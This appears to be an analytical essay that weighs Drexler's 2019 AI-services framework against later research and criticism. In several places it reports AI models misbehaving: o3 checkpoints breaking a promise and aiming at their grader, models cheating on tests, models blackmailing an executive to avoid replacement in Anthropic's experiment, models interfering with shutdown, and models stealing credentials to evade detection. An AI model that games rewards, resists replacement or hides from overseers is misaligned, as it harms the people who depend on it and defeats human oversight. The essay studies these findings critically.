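The researchers also tested honesty by having a model promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete the job. The late checkpoint broke its promise in 87% of runs when it believed that the grader rewarded finishing the job and the leadership wanted honesty, but in only 9% when it believed the reverse. For an early checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The late checkpoint had already broken its promise in about 87% of runs before it read any documents, so believing that the grader rewarded finishing made little difference. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty did change its behaviour. This is worrying because it means the model kept its word mostly when it thought it was being scored for doing so.

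This affects how to read section 18 of Drexler's report, where he argues that reinforcement learning systems "do not seek RL rewards". He meant that the training system provides rewards and does not collect them, and that the trained agent does not value the rewards that guide its training. The first claim is still correct. The second is true of some trained agents but seems false of others, since a model can learn enough about its training to aim at the score.

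The evidence for this is moderate. It comes mainly from checkpoints of a 2025 model, and OpenAI never sold those checkpoints. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026), an independent researcher reported finding no such effect when using the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. Olmo's training differs from o3's in many ways, so this doesn't undermine the o3 result, but it suggests that reinforcement learning doesn't always have this effect. Højmark and colleagues found the effect in two models that had learned to cheat on tests. Cheating raised the average shift towards the grader from 33 to 86 percentage points in OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5.

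### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

A trait can spread during training even if nobody rewards it directly. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) uses a toy model in which a system is rewarded only for the quality of its actions, but some actions also have an irrelevant trait. The trait became more common during training when it tended to accompany good actions, and rarer when it tended to accompany poor ones.

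Thinking about the grader could spread in the same way. Suppose a model begins 1% of its attempts by working out what the grader checks, and that these succeed 60% of the time while the others succeed 50%. If each round of training reweights the two kinds of attempt in proportion to their success rates, the odds that an attempt begins this way grow by a factor of 1.2 per round. After 25 rounds, the odds have grown about 95-fold, and nearly half of all attempts begin this way.

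A trick that works on only one kind of exercise might be better there. If its odds grow by a factor of 1.5 each time its own kind comes up, and the 25 rounds are divided equally among *k* kinds, its odds grow by 1.5^(25/*k*) in total. The trick is ahead with two kinds, where its odds grow 159-fold, but with three they grow only 29-fold, and it falls behind thinking about the grader, which helps with every kind.

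Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues, gives a general framework for measuring such pressures. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* reached the same hypothesis with a simpler mathematical model, in which reward-seeking can start out extremely rare and still dominate if training is varied enough.

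If these predictions are right, Drexler's argument has a gap. He expected optimisation to sharpen a system's focus on its task, which is plausible for a system trained only on translation. But companies now train one model on a great variety of exercises and sell it for almost any job. Because the tasks vary but are all graded, optimisation may teach the model to seek high grades. This prediction is still largely theoretical, and nobody has shown that variety caused the change in o3. Developers could also counter the effect by making graders harder to fool or by rewarding models for reporting faulty tests.

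A model that seeks reward need not seek power, because it can get a high score on a bounded task and stop. But Højmark and colleagues warn that such a model has no reason to behave as its developers intend when nobody is grading it, and that in the extreme case it might try to take control of the grading itself. A model doing a series of bounded tasks would then resemble Minsky's chess player, whose narrow goal justifies a very broad subgoal.

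### Seeking power for later use

Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), the best-known experiment on self-preservation, placed 16 models from several developers in simulated companies. In one scenario, a model that managed a company's email learned that an executive planned to replace the model that afternoon and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash tried to blackmail him in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Instructions not to use personal information as leverage reduced the blackmail but didn't eliminate it; one rate fell from 96% to 37%.

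In the main version, the model's instructions gave it the goal of promoting American industrial competitiveness, and the executive wanted to replace the model with a system that had a different goal. Promoting competitiveness is a goal that can never be completed. Bostrom's thesis implies that an agent with such a goal has a reason to avoid replacement, and Drexler agrees, so the result doesn't count against him. Anthropic also ran a version in which the replacement would have the same goals, and most models still blackmailed the executive in some runs.

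The version with the shared goals is the best evidence so far of self-preservation for its own sake, but it is weak. Anthropic had designed the scenario so that blackmail was an obvious way out and harmless options were scarce. A model trained on thousands of thrillers might just be continuing the story, since a secret affair and a deadline in the same inbox strongly suggest blackmail. In a further test, Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of the runs where it wrote that it was a test. This could mean that models behave worse when they believe the stakes are real, but after the security incidents, Anthropic warned against inferring what a model believes from what it writes. The study also concerned models from 2025, and Anthropic had not seen the behaviour in actual use.

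Reward-seeking could also hide a further aim. Højmark and colleagues distinguish models that want approval for its own sake from models that want it to avoid modification or gain influence later. Their measurement can't separate the two, because both kinds of model do what they think the grader rewards.

So far the bounded-goals claim holds up as an argument about what a bounded task gives an agent reason to do. No experiment described here has shown an agent with a capped, finished task collecting resources or avoiding shutdown to serve a later goal. The claim is much less reliable as a prediction of behaviour, since models with bounded tasks have cheated, broken promises and interfered with shutdown. They did so because their training did not make them treat limits as part of the task.

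A direct test would give agents a job with a fixed budget and a clear end, along with chances to acquire money, access or protection that would be useless for the job but useful afterwards. The claim would be seriously weakened if agents spent part of their budget on acquiring these, and refuted if they did so more often as training made them better and more efficient at the job. The test should include agents that keep notes from one job to the next, because an agent with no memory of earlier jobs could not plan to use an account it opened last week. For agents with notes, each job would still be bounded, but the benefits of the extra access could last as long as the notes did.

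## How Drexler and others have reassessed the framework

Drexler has revisited his 2019 model several times, and he has conceded much more about how developers build AI than about the value of open-ended agents. He published the report a month before OpenAI described GPT-2, an early large language model, so his first corrections concerned what such models could do. Many of his corrections predate the security incidents and the experiments on reward-seeking, and some of his reassurances have not held up.

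### Drexler's corrections in 2023

In 2023 Drexler went through the report section by section and commented on what language models had changed. He thought the abstract model still fitted reality quite well, although the technology had turned out very different from anything he had expected.

Drexler's clearest correction is about specialisation. He had pictured specialised systems that each provided a specialised service. The tasks are still as narrow as they were in 2019, but one general technology turned out to translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He concluded that general ability makes narrow roles easier to fill, because a developer can adapt one model to a task with instructions alone or with a little further training, called fine-tuning.

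He also gave up part of his argument that AGI agents would be harder to build. In 2019 he had objected that putting every ability into one agent hides the complexity without removing it. He now accepted that a language model does put broad ability into one system, and that this undercut his objection "significantly (but not decisively)". This matters for the value claim. If an AGI agent costs an extra *d* to build and creates risks worth *r*, the claim amounts to

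*V*(*S* + *A*) − *V*(*S*) < *d* + *r*.

General models lower *d*. The builder also bears only part of *r*, because much of the harm from a dangerous agent would fall on others. A small gain in value could therefore make building the agent worthwhile for the builder, even if doing so is bad for the world.

Drexler came close to this conclusion himself. He wrote that general agentic systems might be "more directly accessible than previously thought", and that people would probably develop them even though services had made them less valuable. In 2019 he already expected somebody to build AGI agents unless others prevented it, so the only change is his view that they might be easier to develop. That change weakens the claim that services would come before general agents, because when the same model can run a translation service or an agent, the agent is delayed only by the time it takes to write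 the scaffold.

In another comment, Drexler qualified his argument about bounded goals. He warned that language models, which learn to imitate all sorts of people, could readily act out the worst behaviour expected of agents, whether or not it was rational. A model could therefore seek power even during a bounded task because it is imitating a character who would, as may have happened in Anthropic's blackmail experiment.

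Two of his comments have held up poorly. He considered reinforcement learning in realistic environments more hazardous than learning focused on particular tasks, and was reassured that models had acquired their world knowledge with little or none of it. Developers have since trained agents in many environments, and Anthropic produced new ones faster than it could check them. He also wrote that language models do not look for easier ways to increase their rewards, but later checkpoints of OpenAI's o3 increasingly chose to satisfy their grader.

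### The open agency model

In 2023, Drexler described how people could use very capable models on large projects without handing the whole job to one agent. He called this arrangement an open agency. It separates proposing, choosing and acting, which a single agent would combine.

In one of Drexler's examples, a company wants to build a factory. It prompts several generative models with the goal, and they produce many different plans. Other models compare the plans and look for flaws, which helps people choose one. Agents then carry out the steps, each with a schedule and a budget, while separate systems monitor the results so that people can revise the plan. Drexler also gives a smaller example, travel planning, in which the only bounded action is making the reservations.

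Separating planning from action has several safety advantages. One system has to write the plan down so that another can act on it, and reviewers can reject a poorly explained plan. People change the goal by changing the prompt, and no agent has a long-standing goal to defend. Most proposals are discarded, but little is lost because they are only text.

Drexler stressed that these are roles, not systems, and that one very capable model could fill all of them, so the open agency model no longer depends on the composition claim. But it does depend on diversity, because he relied on diverse critics to catch bad plans. If three independent critics each caught 80% of bad plans, together they would miss only 0.2³, or 0.8%. If the critics were copies of the model that wrote the plan, and all missed the same 10% of bad plans, they would miss at least 10% however many copies the company added.

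Drexler had no objection to single agents for narrow tasks such as driving a car or playing a board game. That would probably include a coding agent working on one ticket. But he noted that agents built on language models are opaque and unitary, and "perhaps not the best point of departure" for developing safe AI. The industry started with such agents anyway. Anthropic's dynamic workflows have since moved part of the way towards an open agency by using separate agents to do the work and check it. However, Claude draws up the plan itself, whereas in Drexler's design people choose among rival proposals.

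One reader objected that an open agency would be too slow in a conflict. The reader argued that somebody will build unitary agents because they are economically and militarily attractive. A hostile one could observe, decide and act while an agency was still passing proposals between its parts, so defenders would need unitary agents too, in the reader's view. Another reader replied that a self-modifying system would fail acceptance testing, since the system in the field would no longer be the one that passed the tests. The first reader answered that self-modification was irrelevant, and that a unitary agent's advantage came from deciding quickly with the whole situation in one context.

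This objection is strong for cyber defence, where an attack may take minutes, and much weaker for building a factory. Drexler already accepted in 2019 that people would delegate tactical decisions that are too fast for them to make. But if a conflict consisted almost entirely of such decisions, people would have few choices left.

### Barnett's critique and the composition claim

Also in 2023, the AI researcher Matthew Barnett argued that Drexler's report had missed the importance of foundation models. He read the report as suggesting that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task, using as little computing as the task required, though he allowed that Drexler might not have intended this. On this reading, automation would spread through the economy gradually, starting with the tasks that were cheapest to automate.

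Barnett thought this made sense in 2018, when training budgets were tiny, but not when adequate performance could require 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. He gave a made-up example. If every task cost $1 trillion to automate separately, companies would work through them slowly. If a general model cost $999 billion and each further task cost $1 billion, the cost of automating *n* tasks would be

999 + *n* billion dollars, instead of 1,000*n* billion.

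With a general model, automating ten tasks would cost about $1 trillion instead of $10 trillion. Almost no tasks would be worth automating until somebody had paid for that model, but many would be afterward. Barnett expected a few companies to dominate because only they could afford to build it. He also expected most AI systems to descend from a handful of base models and inherit their flaws, though he thought the concentration might make development easier to control.

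He did not think specialisation would disappear. A general model is expensive to run, so a company might fine-tune it for one job and then compress it. A chief executive's job might need every ability the model has, while translation could run on a much smaller model. Overall, he thought the core of Drexler's model needed an update but was not necessarily wrong.

Several readers defended Drexler. One remembered him saying that he could easily imagine the whole ecosystem of services on one floor of DeepMind's building, so concentration did not contradict the model. Barnett agreed but replied that foundation models made concentration almost certain. Another reader pointed to section 21 of the report, where Drexler explains that a system with a narrow goal can have broad knowledge. This corrects anyone who thinks he predicted specialists with only narrow knowledge, but it doesn't answer Barnett,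 whose argument was about sharing the cost of training.

A harsher critic in the same discussion thought Barnett had been too generous in crediting Drexler with foreseeing millions of AI systems instead of one that acts as a unified entity. The critic objected that copies of GPT-4 had the same values and memories and no internal factions, which made them much closer to one big agent than to Drexler's modular economy. Barnett answered that GPT-4 was a bounded service that did not coordinate with its copies to pursue long-term goals. The critic suggested making forecasts and looking again in two years.

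After more than three years, the critic has proved right about the lack of variety, because copies of one model share faults and cheating spread easily among the agents in Vaid's experiments. But Barnett has so far been right that copies do not act as one agent. Anthropic found no coordination between copies of Claude in its security incidents, and the agents in Vaid's teams had no common aim.

Drexler tried to rescue the composition claim in his June 2025 essay *Orchestrating Intelligence*. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly proportional to its number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text it learns from. Developers increase the text in step with the parameters, so the computing grows with the square of the model's size. The computing that trains one model with 500 billion parameters could therefore train 100 models with 50 billion each, or 10,000 with 5 billion.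 The 100 smaller models would have ten times as many parameters in total, and each would need less computing to run.

The obvious reply is that every specialist has to learn the same basics. If a fraction *g* of each smaller model went on knowledge that all of them share, the 100 models would hold

5,000(1 − *g*) + 50*g* billion parameters' worth of distinct knowledge.

This falls to the large model's 500 billion only when *g* reaches about 91%, so Drexler's arithmetic holds even with a good deal of duplication. The step from storing knowledge to using it is weaker. A small model may store plenty of cardiology knowledge and still be poor at completing long tasks, which is the skill agents need most.

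Drexler assigned that skill to large general models, which would direct the specialists. He admitted that results had been limited, partly because experts in a field seldom know how to train models, and that teaching one model everything had proved "unexpectedly powerful". He expected these barriers to fall quickly as AI took over coordination and helped experts build their own models. His evidence was thin. He supported his claim that industry was already reorganising in this way with an AI-written summary of another AI-written report, which he said he hadn't checked, and he asked readers not to cite its details. One of his better examples was Biomni, a research system from Stanford in which a language model directs 150 biomedical tools, 105 software packages and 59 databases, though most of these are ordinary software, not specialist models.

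*Beyond Monoliths* (2025) argues for composition but describes building ever-larger generalist models as "the prevailing approach". It compares relying on one large model to asking a general practitioner to perform brain surgery. Eighteen months after Drexler's essay, the leading coding agents still run on general models, and Anthropic uses one for hundreds of kinds of research task.

The composition claim was therefore wrong about where broad ability comes from. Ngo and Shah, who in 2019 expected integrated systems to overtake separate services, came closer. The claim describes how people organise the work more accurately, although the parts of today's products differ mostly in their instructions, whereas Drexler expected them to differ in what they can do.

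### A fair reading or a forecast recast

At the turn of 2026 Drexler published two essays that bear directly on agent products. *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* appeared in November 2025, and he revised it two months later and renamed it *The Resource Frame*. Between the two versions he published *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, in which he admits that the first essay's original title "drops important qualifiers".

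In the *Framework* essay, Drexler writes that agentic workflows organise task-focused behaviour rather than the autonomous pursuit of goals, and that his framework anticipated this direction. He also calls his work conditional analysis, not prediction, meaning that he assumes a good outcome and reasons backwards to what it would require. "Predictions and odds are for spectators," he writes, while participants weigh options.

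Drexler can fairly count task-focused agents in his favour. His 2019 report already did so in several places, so he did not invent a category of "stable agents" after Claude Code succeeded.

It is harder to accept both the credit for Drexler and his disclaimer that he was not predicting. Agent products can vindicate him only if he was, and in that case his mistakes should count as well. The disclaimer fits his recent essays, but he had called the 2019 model mostly descriptive, and the 2019 report forecasts what senior decision makers "will likely" do. His wording in 2026 also obscures what he got wrong. He refers to "diverse models composed into systems", but agent teams often consist of copies of one model. He cites a February 2024 article as evidence of a trend towards systems with several components, but a single general model with a search tool would count as one, and he had expected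 separately built specialists.

| In 2019 | Later | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Specialised systems provide specialised services | One general technology fills many roles (2023) | Openly conceded |
| An AGI agent hides complexity without removing it | Language models undercut this, though not decisively (2023) | Partly conceded |
| Composing focused components is the best way to get broad ability | General models direct specialists (2025) | Kept, with a general model at the centre |
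| AGI agents offer no compelling value | A unified autonomous agent "seems useless, or worse" (2026) | Stated more strongly |
| Most passages describe what developers will, or readily could, do | The essays describe options, not predictions (2026) | Harder to test |

The charge of reinterpretation is therefore partly right. Drexler publicly corrected himself in 2023, and in 2025 he wrote that he had had "no idea" how strong and general language models could be, but the *Framework* essay leaves this out. He says that Claude identified and summarised the core of his series for that essay, and that he then steered and edited the text. Its wording is therefore a poorer guide to his views than his 2023 comments, and one reader of *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI* dismissed it as a string of vague metaphors.

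*The Resource Frame* changes the argument. Drexler writes there that people who fear autonomous AI need to show that every sufficiently capable system becomes a dangerous agent, while he needs to show only that some way of building capable systems keeps them bounded and steerable. He is right that one example would refute the claim about every system, and today's products may already supply it. But the people he is answering don't need that claim, since a single dangerous agent could be enough to cause the harm they fear. If each of 1,000 developers had an independent one-in-1,000 chance of building one, the chance that at least one of them did would be about 63%. The existence of a safe design is therefore reassuring only if developers use it or if defences can handle those who don't.

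The existence claim, that people could do without open-ended agents, is also much weaker than Drexler's 2019 value claim, that people would gain little by building them.

### Judgements by others in 2026

In *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, Cotton-Barratt recommends Drexler's recent essays but lists questions they barely address. These include when people would want agents even if they had plenty of powerful non-agentic AI, and what to make of the trend towards very large models that only a few companies can afford, which is close to Barnett's point. A reader who had taken part in the 2019 discussion complained that Drexler had ignored such questions even when others raised them. Section 12 of the report offers an answer to the question about agents, which is that people want particular things done, but Drexler wrote it before anyone could buy a general agent. He has published no comparable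 analysis of why people now pay for general agents.

In the comments on *How (and why) to read Drexler on AI*, a critic questioned Drexler's record as a forecaster, citing an evaluation of seven futurists' 30-year predictions from 1995 in which he came last. He had expected advanced nanotechnology, uploaded minds and a large part of the economy outside the solar system by 2026. Cotton-Barratt replied that Drexler might have been wrong only about the dates, and that he is better at describing possible technologies than at timing them. Another reader recalled that in 1986 Drexler had predicted a worldwide hypertext system within a decade, which hardly anyone else imagined. The 2019 report gives no dates, so his timing errors are weak evidence against it. But they are a reason not to accept "it hasn't happened yet" as a defence of claims that events seem to contradict.

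Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave Drexler more credit in *Import AI 441* (January 2026). He wrote that Drexler had intuited, before ChatGPT, that people would first meet powerful AI as a set of improving services rather than as an inscrutable independent agent. In the same issue, Clark describes setting research agents to work before a dawn hike and coming back to reports on solar panel prices, the history of seatbelts and progress in AI. Each report would have taken him about a week. He chose these bounded tasks himself, so his experience supports the credit he gives Drexler.

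He expects his agents to change. He plans to build "lieutenant agents" to hand out work while he sleeps, and imagines agents acting increasingly of their own free will, guided by a general impression of his personality and goals. Such an assistant would be much closer to the open-ended agent that Drexler thought people wouldn't need.

By the summer of 2026, the argument had turned to whether AI systems have goals at all. In *What Does AI Want?*, the philosopher Maarten Boudry draws on Drexler's point that training selects parameters for their performance on tasks, not whole systems for their survival. He distinguishes the drives of evolved animals from the narrow targets people give to machines, and writes that AI systems left alone would sit there until the end of time. Products such as OpenClaw weaken that claim because they already start on a timer, although a person sets it up. His claim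 that these systems want nothing beyond what people have programmed into them is weaker still, because nobody deliberately programmed o3's later checkpoints to favour their grader.

Boudry also reported a dispute between Séb Krier of Google and the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that had published a plan for a safer transition to advanced AI. Krier objected that the plan assumed capable AI must be a unitary entity with its own drives. In *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A*, the group accused him of misrepresenting the plan. Boudry quotes their defence that people inside the leading laboratories routinely describe AI systems as having motivations because it helps them predict what the systems will do. Anthropic's account of its security incidents partly supports them, since the company used terms such as recklessness for tendencies that reappeared when it reran the models. But a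 tendency to press on with a task is not a lasting goal, so the use of such terms doesn't settle whether capable AI must have drives of its own.

Some of Boudry's readers thought agents had already refuted both him and Drexler. One wrote that chatbots had no goals a year earlier, but that agents now pursued them for about an hour, and that this time was doubling every seven months. The figure resembles METR's time horizon, which does not measure how long an agent keeps a goal. Another reader pointed out that in the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's models had stolen login details and used a series of short-lived machines to avoid detection, and called this functional self-preservation. The example is alarming, but hiding can also serve the task, since a model cannot finish its exercise if security staff shut it out of the system.

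The first reader also expected agents to develop a coherent identity and lasting goals soon, but Drexler disagrees. In *The Resource Frame* he accepts that persistent memory and accumulated skills will become valuable, but denies that a continuing "self" with a drive to preserve itself would help with any task. An agent could keep notes for years without developing such a self. There is little evidence on this yet, because most experiments on shutdown and cheating used agents with no memory of earlier jobs.
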